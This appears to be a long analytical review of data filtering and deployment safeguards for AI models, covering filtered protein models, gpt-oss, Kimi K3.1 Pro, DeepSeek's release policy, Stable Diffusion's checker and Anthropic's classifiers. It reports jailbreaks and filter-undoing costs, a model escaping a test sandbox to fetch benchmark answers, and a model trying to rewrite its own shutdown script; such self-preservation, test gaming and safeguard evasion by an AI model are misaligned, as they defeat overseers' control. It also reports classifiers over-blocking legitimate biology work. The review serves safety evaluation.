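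They trained models from scratch using the design of ESM-2, a popular family of protein models, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on a public collection of about 49.5 million protein sequences and others on filtered copies of it. For the two narrower filters, they trained models only up to 650 million parameters.

| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
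|---|---|---|
| Viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Viruses that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Protein data is much easier to filter than web text because public databases record which organism each sequence came from. The team could select viruses by label, without a classifier. They deliberately made the widest filter less precise, and it removed more than four non-viral proteins for each viral one.

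The first test hides one amino acid at a time, at a position called a residue, and checks how much probability the model gives to the right answer. Over *n* residues, the score is

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(correct residue).

Filtering that raises the loss by *d* multiplies the typical probability of the right answer by *e*^(−*d*). For example, a rise of 0.173 lowers that probability by about 16%.

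The second test uses experiments in which laboratories made many mutated versions of a protein and measured how well each one worked. The model ranks the same versions, and its score is the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the third test, the model predicts which parts of a protein touch when it folds, considering only pairs at least 24 places apart in the chain.

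### What the models lost

The table shows how removing all viral sequences from the training data affected results on the viral protein tests. The last column gives the cost of the computing needed to undo the widest filter, with recovery measured by the hidden-residue test.

| Parameters | Hidden residues: fall in probability of the right answer | Mutations: change in correlation | Contacts: change in precision | Cost of undoing the filter |
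|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.6% | +0.001 | Little change | Under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 2% | −0.002 | Little change | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 7% | −0.019 | −1.6 points | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 12% | −0.068 | −1.7 points | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 16% | −0.124 | −2.8 points | $47 to $79 |

On non-viral proteins, the probability assigned to the correct hidden residue changed by less than 1% at every model size, and the mutation scores barely changed. The largest models became slightly better at predicting contacts. The filtering was therefore selective, and even the widest filter did no measurable harm to predictions of hidden residues in other proteins.

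Filtering reduced the models' ability to handle viral proteins but did not eliminate it. On 18 of the viral mutation experiments, the largest unfiltered model had an average correlation of about 0.26, and the one with the widest filter had 0.14. Both correlations are weak. ESM-2 is worse on viruses than other protein models, so there was less ability for filtering to remove. The researchers also trained for less time than ESM-2's original developers did, and the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when they stopped, so a fully trained model would probably lose more.

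#### Mostly retroviruses

Maiwald and colleagues divided the viral test proteins into five groups. Human viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens made up 28% of the test proteins but accounted for 82% of the total loss at 650 million parameters. The probability of the right answer fell by about 30% in that group, 7% for the listed pathogens, and less than 1% for influenza A.

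Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for most of this. They made up about 63% of the test proteins in the worst-affected group and, in the largest model, roughly three quarters of the loss across viral families. The unfiltered models also predicted this family best, and families that those models predicted well tended to lose more. Retroviruses were the only family with a clear loss on mutations.

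A developer worried about pandemic influenza would have gained almost nothing from the filter, apparently because the unfiltered model was not much better at influenza than the filtered one. The phrase "concentrated in human-infecting viruses" therefore makes the filter sound more reassuring than it is.

It also explains why a narrow filter had such a large effect. In the 650-million-parameter model, removing only sequences from human viruses raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences but raised the loss by 0.161, only 1.6 times as much. The gap between wide and narrow filters grew with model size.

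### Larger models lose more and cost more to restore

Filtering out viral sequences reduces performance on viruses more in larger models, because they would have learned more from those sequences. From the smallest model to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the models trained without viruses. On non-viral mutations, both rose by about 0.23. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering text data has a larger effect on larger models.

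Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need less data to recover, since they learn more from each sequence. The larger models did learn faster, but their gap was so much larger that they needed more data overall. Each sequence also takes more computation in a larger model, which further increases the computation needed to recover.

Even so, undoing the filter in the largest model cost at most about $80, less than 0.5% of the roughly $20,000 it would cost to train that model from scratch at the same prices. The $80 was for the slowest case. The same model regained its ability to predict viral mutations for roughly $16 to $23, and a model with 650 million parameters regained its performance on the worst-affected group of human viruses for $2 or less.

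The researchers suggest that the cost of restoring the knowledge could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Extending their trend to 100 billion parameters gives a cost between $3,000 and $15,000, which would deter a hobbyist but not a funded laboratory. This is a very rough estimate, since they trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. They also tested only one way of restoring the knowledge and note that cheaper ones may exist.

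### Why recovery went further than in the language model

This experiment differed from *Deep Ignorance* in how much performance fine-tuning restored, rather than in price. The protein models regained essentially all of their average performance on viruses, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered language models were still behind the unfiltered one at the end of fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that one of O'Brien's runs cost about $50, based on their reading that the 17 hours of computing he reported covered four runs. The cost of full recovery in the language model is unknown.

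The protein models' recovery was also more than superficial. When the researchers trained the largest restored model and its unfiltered counterpart further on the same laboratory results, the two scored within 0.001 of each other on new viral experiments. Scores on a few individual experiments lagged after recovery, the worst by 0.136.

Most viral sequences are in public databases, already labelled, so someone who wants to undo the filter can download almost exactly what it removed. Good biothreat text is much more expensive to assemble, by O'Brien's estimate. This difference matters a great deal outside the laboratory, but it cannot explain the experimental results by itself, because both teams already had the data and neither counted the cost of collecting it. The share of the removed material that each team put back may matter more, though neither team tested this. The protein team used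 all the viral sequences, while O'Brien's team used a set of papers that was probably a small part of what their blocklist had caught.

**Model size.** The researchers tested the effect of size only within protein models, where larger models took more compute to restore. O'Brien's language models were more than twice the size of the largest protein model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, his longest attack used about 13 × 10¹⁸ operations, whereas restoring the largest protein model took 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸. If language models follow the same trend, O'Brien's attack may have stopped too early. This is only a guess, because the two kinds of model are so different.

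Researchers restore a protein model by training it to fill in viral sequences, then test it on the same task. O'Brien's exam questions differed from the retraining task, and many were about facts that a given paper might not mention. A general skill probably returns faster than separate facts, but no one has compared the two directly.

One result supports this explanation. Training the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of its gap on viral mutations with the unfiltered model, as measured before the unfiltered model had any such training. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. O'Brien's filtered models gained nothing from harmless Wikipedia articles, but the protein training was closer to its test because it involved the same kind of prediction on other proteins.

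In models with 650 million parameters, removing some viral families from the training data hurt predictions mainly for those families. The models seem to need data on a family to predict its sequences well, so their ability is less general than the mutation result suggests.

The researchers also tested whether retroviruses alone had made recovery look easy. When they left that family out of the retraining data, restoring performance on the other viruses took about the same effort.

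### What vaccine researchers lose

The filter weakens predictions that designers of vaccines and antiviral drugs need. HIV researchers would lose the most, while influenza researchers would lose little. A vaccine laboratory could restore the model for the same $80 as anyone else if its staff can do the training. The restored model is slightly worse on non-viral proteins, so a laboratory studying both viruses and their human hosts may need to keep both versions.

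Some virologists build their own models instead. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which introduces a model called LucaVirus, cites biosafety as one reason general biological models have been of limited use in virology. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes another viral model, lists similar restrictions on Evo, the open version of the protein model ESM3, and the web server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Its developers trained on viruses anyway and judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in their data infect humans. Such models restore the capabilities that filtering removed, and if a model's weights are public, those capabilities are available to anyone, not only legitimate users.

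Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five levels by how much it could add to a model's dangerous abilities, with a system for governing newly created data. The protein results give this idea some support. If a model needs data on a viral family to predict its sequences well, withholding new data on a dangerous family should keep models weak on that family and do little harm to their performance elsewhere. Withholding new data would not help with the hundreds of thousands of viral sequences already in the public collection that the researchers used.

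## gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro: filtered models released with open weights

A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, so it has to decide beforehand whether the model is safe enough. Two companies have cited data filtering when explaining an open-weight release. OpenAI filtered out text about weapons before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026. OpenAI tested what its model could do after hostile fine-tuning, and Moonshot reported no such test. Only Moonshot compared its model with an unfiltered version.

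### OpenAI's worst-case test

gpt-oss came in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. In the model card, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge. It had reused filters made for GPT-4o, an earlier hosted model, which target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. The card gives no recall or precision for them.

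In addition to filtering, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm themselves, because they assumed that someone else would do so after release. They trained one version for biology and another for hacking, and measured how capable each was. This avoids the difficulty of estimating a filter's recall. If the filter had missed a lot, the fine-tuned models should do well on the tests, and the company would find out before release.

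Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The fine-tuned models did worse than o3 in both areas. They were also compared with existing open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. The team concluded that gpt-oss might slightly raise the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

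The filter seems to have had little effect on this outcome. gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, so it might well have passed the same test without filtering. Nobody can be sure, because OpenAI did not publish results for an unfiltered gpt-oss.

OpenAI's worst-case test was demanding because OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most attackers. But an attacker can keep trying for years, with data and training methods that did not exist in August 2025, so the result is better read as a lower bound on the worst case. The comparison with other open models will stay valid for longer, because an attacker has little reason to use gpt-oss once people can download a much stronger model.

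### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Most of the new training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 had escaped a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

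Moonshot found that the model steadily improved at finding and exploiting software flaws during this training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material scattered through the general data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and the final training on tasks) and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, which is hard to reconcile with the security tasks, although they may have been a small part of a broad mix.

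The company may also have had legal reasons. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that help find vulnerabilities, as Baptista reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Moonshot's filter came much later in training than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. K3.1 Pro started from K3 and kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking, so the filter could limit only what the new training added. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking as of June 2026. The security firm Irregular ran its own copy of K3 for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and found it particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

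### Two tasks out of 21

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test. In this test, according to Maier, the model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and must produce a working exploit within three attempts. The table's last column is calculated.

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
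| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% | 9.5% | 19 |

Removing the data lowered the success rate by 9.5 percentage points, or about a tenth, from 90.5% to 81%. This means the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and a company could report whichever figure suits it. The doubled failure rate matters more to someone who wants to break into one particular system, since it is the chance that the model is no use to them. The change makes little difference to someone who will attack any system that turns out to be vulnerable, because a success rate of 81% is nearly as good for them as 90.5%.

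A third comparison is less flattering to the filter. The new training with security data raised K3's score by 57.2 points, and removing that data prevented only part of the rise:

share prevented = (90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%.

The other 83% came from training that was supposed to contain no security material. O'Brien's weak filter, by comparison, removed 84% of the unfiltered model's above-chance score on the cloze test. The 17% and 84% figures have different baselines, but the gap between them is very large.

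Even the 17% is uncertain, because the test was probably small. All four scores in the table match multiples of 1/21 after rounding. If each score is the share of tasks solved, a test with fewer than 200 tasks must have had 21 of them, or a multiple of 21. With 21 tasks, the released model solved 17 and the other version 19. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the test would need about 100 tasks to clearly distinguish a gap of 9.5 points from noise. The improvement over K3, from 7 tasks to 17, is too large to explain by chance.

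The limit of three attempts also matters, since an attacker can make more. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, a score of 81% over three attempts would mean that each attempt succeeds about 42% of the time. At least one of five attempts would then succeed 94% of the time, which is higher than the unfiltered version's score over three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and the model may be unable to complete some in any number of attempts, so two more attempts would raise the score by less than this.

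Maier welcomes the rare comparison but notes that outsiders cannot check it because Moonshot has not published the test. The test also covers only one skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests narrow skills separately from performance on "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a multi-step attack. A model might lose a little skill at writing exploits but none at running a long attack, or the reverse.

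Moonshot also did not say whether fine-tuning would restore the missing skill. The computing might not cost much. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, 15 times as many as O'Brien's models have in total. His longest fine-tuning run cost about $100, so an attacker who needed the same amount of text would pay about $1,500. Spreading such a large model over many processors would add to that, and teaching a skill by reinforcement learning could cost much more. But an attacker may not need to restore the skill, because V4.1-Flash, which is also open, scored slightly higher on Moonshot's own figures.

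### The "absolute frontier"

Moonshot told Baptista that it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company argues that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that capability should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, for example by letting organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

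The three-month delay is valuable because software makers can use the stronger closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable open model.

But the standard compares models' capabilities without accounting for how much of those capabilities attackers can use. Deployment filters may keep an attacker from getting as much out of a closed model as its test scores suggest, so an open model that scores lower could still be the best hacking tool available to that person. The most capable open models are a more relevant comparison for what people can use without supervision, and OpenAI included that comparison in its assessment of gpt-oss.

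On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro scored just above DeepSeek's open model before the removal and just below it afterward. This is a better argument for the filter than the one Moonshot chose, though it depends on a gap of perhaps one task in each case.

The absolute frontier also moves, so each time a closed developer releases a stronger model, Moonshot's standard permits a stronger open one, whether or not defenders have caught up. A company following it could release a model that does serious damage if a closed competitor had released a more capable one a few months earlier. OpenAI's "High" level is at least meant to stay fixed.

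It is also unclear whether the standard required any filtering. If the best closed models score well above 90.5% on the test, the unfiltered version would have met the standard too, and removing the data was an extra precaution. If they score between 81% and 90.5%, the model met the standard only because the data was removed.

### After the weights appeared

Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November. According to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, they appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face early on 5 November Beijing time, still 4 November in London. The files take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision and 1.4 terabytes when compressed, too much for a home computer. Attackers would have to rent servers or find a company that hosts the model, which puts off casual users more than organised groups.

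The filtered model performs well in general use. 问舟 reports that it came first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, a ranking based in this case on more than 17,500 real working sessions. It is also much more reliable than K3 at running commands on a computer. The published comparison between the filtered and unfiltered versions covers hacking rather than general programming, so filtering may have done some damage to the model's programming ability, but these results rule out severe damage.

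The model's refusals provided little protection. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that it gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but on up to 99.4% after a simple bypass. The paper measured willingness to help rather than skill, so its result does not contradict Moonshot's. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the model's lack of skill, and on the exploit test it lacked the skill for only about one task in five.

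### Why hacking is hard to separate from programming

O'Brien's team could filter out biothreat knowledge with little harm to general science because that knowledge depends largely on the findings of particular papers. Hacking depends much more on general skill. Exploiting a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, working out how it handles input its writer did not expect, then writing a program, running it and correcting it when it fails. Fixing the same flaw involves most of the same steps. A developer could remove every page with the word "exploit" and still leave bug reports, patch descriptions and programmers' arguments about why something crashed. Removing those too would damage the model's ability to write software, which is what most customers pay for.

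Reinforcement learning makes the separation harder still. A program can be tested in seconds, so a model can practise debugging thousands of times and improve without reading any text on security. It cannot practise virology this way, because the experiments need a laboratory. A filter can remove tasks labelled as security, but the model also builds the skill on the remaining tasks. K3.1 Pro's scores fit this explanation, though some of the 83% may have come from security data that the filter missed, and Moonshot has not reported how much it missed.

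Hacking also involves facts, such as the details of a newly disclosed flaw. But an attacker can put those in the prompt, as Moonshot did in its test by supplying the code and a hint. Filtering out facts about known flaws would therefore add little protection against someone who can look them up.

### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that DeepSeek now requires separate approvals for offering a model through its servers and for publishing the model's weights.

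The split exists because the safety checks on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company will therefore switch off those checks and run tests in all four areas on every model it plans to open. ChinaTechNews reports that in an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. Testing only the hosted service would have underestimated the rate for the downloadable model by a factor of more than three.

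DeepSeek assigns each model to one of three tiers for each area of risk. The conditions come from 刘 and 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

| Tier | Compared with other models | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model but below the leading closed models | Analysis against a "red line", strict safeguards, tests without server checks and approval by an ethics committee |
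| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Not allowed unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red line |

Based on Moonshot's figures for hacking alone, K3.1 Pro would fall into L1 as released, because V4.1-Flash scored higher, but into L2 or above if Moonshot had kept the security data. Moonshot's own standard, by contrast, treats only L3 as a red line, meaning a level of risk that the company will not accept.

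Two provisions are relevant to data filtering. 程 reports that, for L2 models, DeepSeek will prefer safeguards that still work after release. This favours changing the training data over server-side checks and over refusals that fine-tuning can undo. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it may pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove dangerous capabilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

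Removing a capability at that point is difficult because the assessment comes after most of the training. DeepSeek could start again with filtered data, but that would be very expensive. It could instead try to erase the knowledge from the finished model, but fine-tuning can quickly undo that. Moonshot repeated only the later stages of training, which costs less than starting again but more than erasing the knowledge, and most of the new skill remained.

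The lower tiers depend on what other companies have released, so they have the same weakness as Moonshot's standard. If someone publishes a dangerous open model, DeepSeek can publish another just below it as L1. One more such model adds little harm if attackers already have the first, but the effects could still accumulate as more companies host such models and more people adapt them. DeepSeek has partly anticipated this. 程 reports that the company's risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one.

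Outsiders will find it hard to tell how strictly DeepSeek applies the policy. The ethics committee has at least seven members, all from the company's own teams, though it can invite outside experts when necessary. The safety margin that an L3 model needs is documented internally.

### How much developers disclose

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems in training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and the tracking of models after release. They note that there has been little research on safety tools made for open-weight models, and argue that developers need to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights.

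By that measure, the two companies disclosed much less than the academic project did.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | gpt-oss | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material removed | Biothreat text | Text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Security data in later training |
| Amount removed | About 8% of documents | About half of several biology datasets | Not reported |
| Recall and precision | 98% and 44% | Not reported | Not reported |
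| Comparison with an unfiltered version | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hostile fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Not reported |

DeepSeek has disclosed even less about its filters. 程's account of the policy mentions strict cleaning and filtering of the pretraining data but gives no figures. DeepSeek promises that every general-purpose release will come with a model card that describes the training data and how it handled personal information, and summarizes test results. 程 does not list a filter's error rates or a comparison with an unfiltered model among the required contents.

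Companies have some reason to withhold details about their filtering. A precise list of what a filter removed would help anyone trying to put it back, and training data is a trade secret. Neither reason applies to recall, precision or the share of documents removed, because these figures reveal almost nothing about the content. Without them, readers cannot tell a thorough filter from a token one. O'Brien has warned that some companies treat filtering as though it had already solved the problem.

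Maier suggests that other developers could, like Moonshot, publish a comparison of their models with and without filtering. Moonshot already has both versions of its model, so extending its comparison would take fairly little work. It could fine-tune both on the same security data, test them again on a few hundred tasks and report whether the gap remains.

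## Filters at deployment: Stable Diffusion and Claude Fable 5

Anyone who downloads gpt-oss or Kimi K3.1 Pro can run it without a deployment filter, so their developers had to consider what the model could do without one. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can rely much more on such a filter. Stable Diffusion 1, released in August 2022, came with a filter that checked its images on the user's own computer. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, runs only on servers belonging to Anthropic and its partners, where users cannot access the filters.

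### An image check that users could leave out

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from public code how Stable Diffusion's checker operates. After the model has made a picture, CLIP turns the picture into an embedding, the kind of numerical summary that LAION had used to match pictures with captions. The checker compares this embedding with 17 fixed ones, each of which represents a sexual concept. If *s*ᵢ is the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and that of concept *i*, the checker blacks out the picture when, for any of the 17,

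*s*ᵢ > *t*ᵢ − *a*.

Each concept has its own threshold *t*ᵢ. The adjustment *a* is normally zero. It becomes positive, which makes the check stricter, when the picture is close to one of three further concepts, all depictions of children.

The developers published the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them, and told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to spare users explicit content. The researchers recovered 15 of the concepts exactly and found close matches for the other two. All 17 concern sex or nudity. The checker did not filter violence or gore, even when the victim was a child, or realistic pictures of real people in invented situations.

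It was also unreliable on the content it did cover. One short prompt produced explicit pictures that passed the check about half the time, and at that rate five attempts give a 97% chance that at least one will pass. The checker also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump close to one of the forbidden concepts.

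*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes a newer method that makes finer comparisons by checking a prompt against whole sets of harmful and harmless concepts instead of one concept at a time. Better accuracy would have fixed many of the checker's mistakes, but it would not have stopped anyone from removing it. The program runs the checker after the picture is finished, so a person running Stable Diffusion at home can use a version without that step. Removing the checker takes no training and does not affect picture quality. The developers themselves had given researchers the model without the checker, and added it only three days before the public release.

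The checker still spared people from seeing explicit pictures they had not asked for, and a company that offered Stable Diffusion through its own website could run the checker where customers could not switch it off. Rando and colleagues thought it too weak for services with high safety standards. They argued that curating the training data was probably much more effective than any output filter, though they did not test this. The developers filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.

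### Classifiers on the server

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how well its deployment filters work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. The team starts by writing a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules let the model explain high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes requests and answers that illustrate the rules, and the team trains the classifiers on these examples and on translated and reworded versions of them. If a new danger appears, the team can update the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

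The request classifier checks the prompt before the main model answers. The output classifier scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through, so the user doesn't have to wait for the whole answer to be checked before seeing any of it.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass, a method that works on nearly all dangerous requests in a field. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions about weapons in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success depended on a bug that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. That version also refused many more harmless requests than later ones. An improved version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, refused more than 95% of attack prompts of kinds it had not been trained on, compared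 with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an additional 0.38% of requests in Anthropic's ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

By the measure Creţu and colleagues used for image generators, an attacker who gets an answer 5% of the time needs 59 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one answer, while an attacker who gets an answer 86% of the time needs two. A patient person could easily make 59 attempts, unless the company closed the account first.

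*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced both the computation needed and the false alarms. The final system begins with a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The table compares this system with three others the team tested. A "serious weakness" there means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

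| System | Added computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Requests refused in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier second | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

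The first row shows a later version of Sharma's design. If this version increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, as the original did, the last system would increase it by about 0.8%.

The improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in the last system in about 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours. At the first system's rate, they would have found about four, but even if the last system were no more secure than the first, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. According to a footnote, experts outside the reward programme also found universal bypasses for the system in the third row, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

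### How Fable 5's filters work

In April 2026 Anthropic judged an earlier model of Fable's class too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic released a public version less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out, and the main change was to the safeguards.

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable's classifiers cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a copy of it). When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's developer guide, companies that connect their own software to Fable have to set up this fallback themselves.

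Falling back to Opus 4.8 is better for users when the classifier misjudges a harmless request, because Opus 4.8 is good enough for most purposes. It is safe only as long as the weaker model lacks the skills that made Fable dangerous or has adequate safeguards of its own.

The announcement reports that Fable made no progress in hacking tests where nobody tried to evade the classifiers. It also says that an outside partner sent Fable single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known ways of getting past safeguards, and Fable complied with none. A reward programme produced no universal bypass in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one during a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal bypasses completely, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

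#### Harmless requests

At launch the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Cunningham and colleagues reported a much lower rate, 0.05%, but they counted single requests rather than sessions. A filter that wrongly stops 0.05% of requests would affect about 1% of sessions with 20 requests each. Fable's filters also cover many subjects besides weapons.

Nearly all of the interventions must have been false alarms. If one session in 10,000 were an attack and the classifiers intervened in 5% of sessions, at most one intervention in 500 would be justified. The developer of a data filter would consider that precision terrible, but it may be acceptable for a deployment filter, because a harmless user who triggers it still gets a somewhat weaker answer and Fable's knowledge remains available to everyone else.

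Fable launched with almost all biology questions blocked, which affected biologists most. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules in August with advice from experts and retrained it. This cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable can now help patients with laboratory results and doctors with more of their clinical work. Professional researchers gained much less, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

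One of Fable's filters applied to requests about developing advanced language models, and at first users could not tell when it had affected their answers. Anthropic had hidden the filter because users can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be more robust. In a message reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic called hiding it "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the filter visible that same week.

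### A bypass and an 18-day shutdown

In June 2026, days after the launch, researchers at Amazon got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, from using either model, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at once, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

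Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. The company tested several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could produce the same results the researchers had obtained from Fable. It explains that the classifiers have a "safety margin". They deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but comparing Fable with other models is the right test, because the bypass adds little danger if anyone can get the same help from a model already on the market.

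The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, and the classifier also flags harmless programming work more often than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government lifted them after Anthropic made security commitments. These include giving officials early access to its most capable models and telling them quickly about serious bypasses.

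Stable Diffusion's checker could not be repaired on this timescale, because every user would have to install the fix. But the central control that made Fable's repair possible also meant that one order cut off all of its users for 18 days, though almost none of them had done anything wrong. People who have downloaded an open-weight model do not face that risk.

### How OpenAI layers its safeguards

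OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company combines several kinds of protection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) lists four layers: OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, limits the files and networks it can reach, uses classifiers to block dangerous requests and actions, and monitors the model so that staff can step in.

OpenAI's mix of safeguards changes as more people get access to the model. During training, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's behaviour and relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use the model in their daily work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code, so isolation protects less. After public release, OpenAI relies on the model's training, on classifiers and on investigations after the fact. Investigators can combine evidence from several accounts, which helps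 against attacks spread across many accounts.

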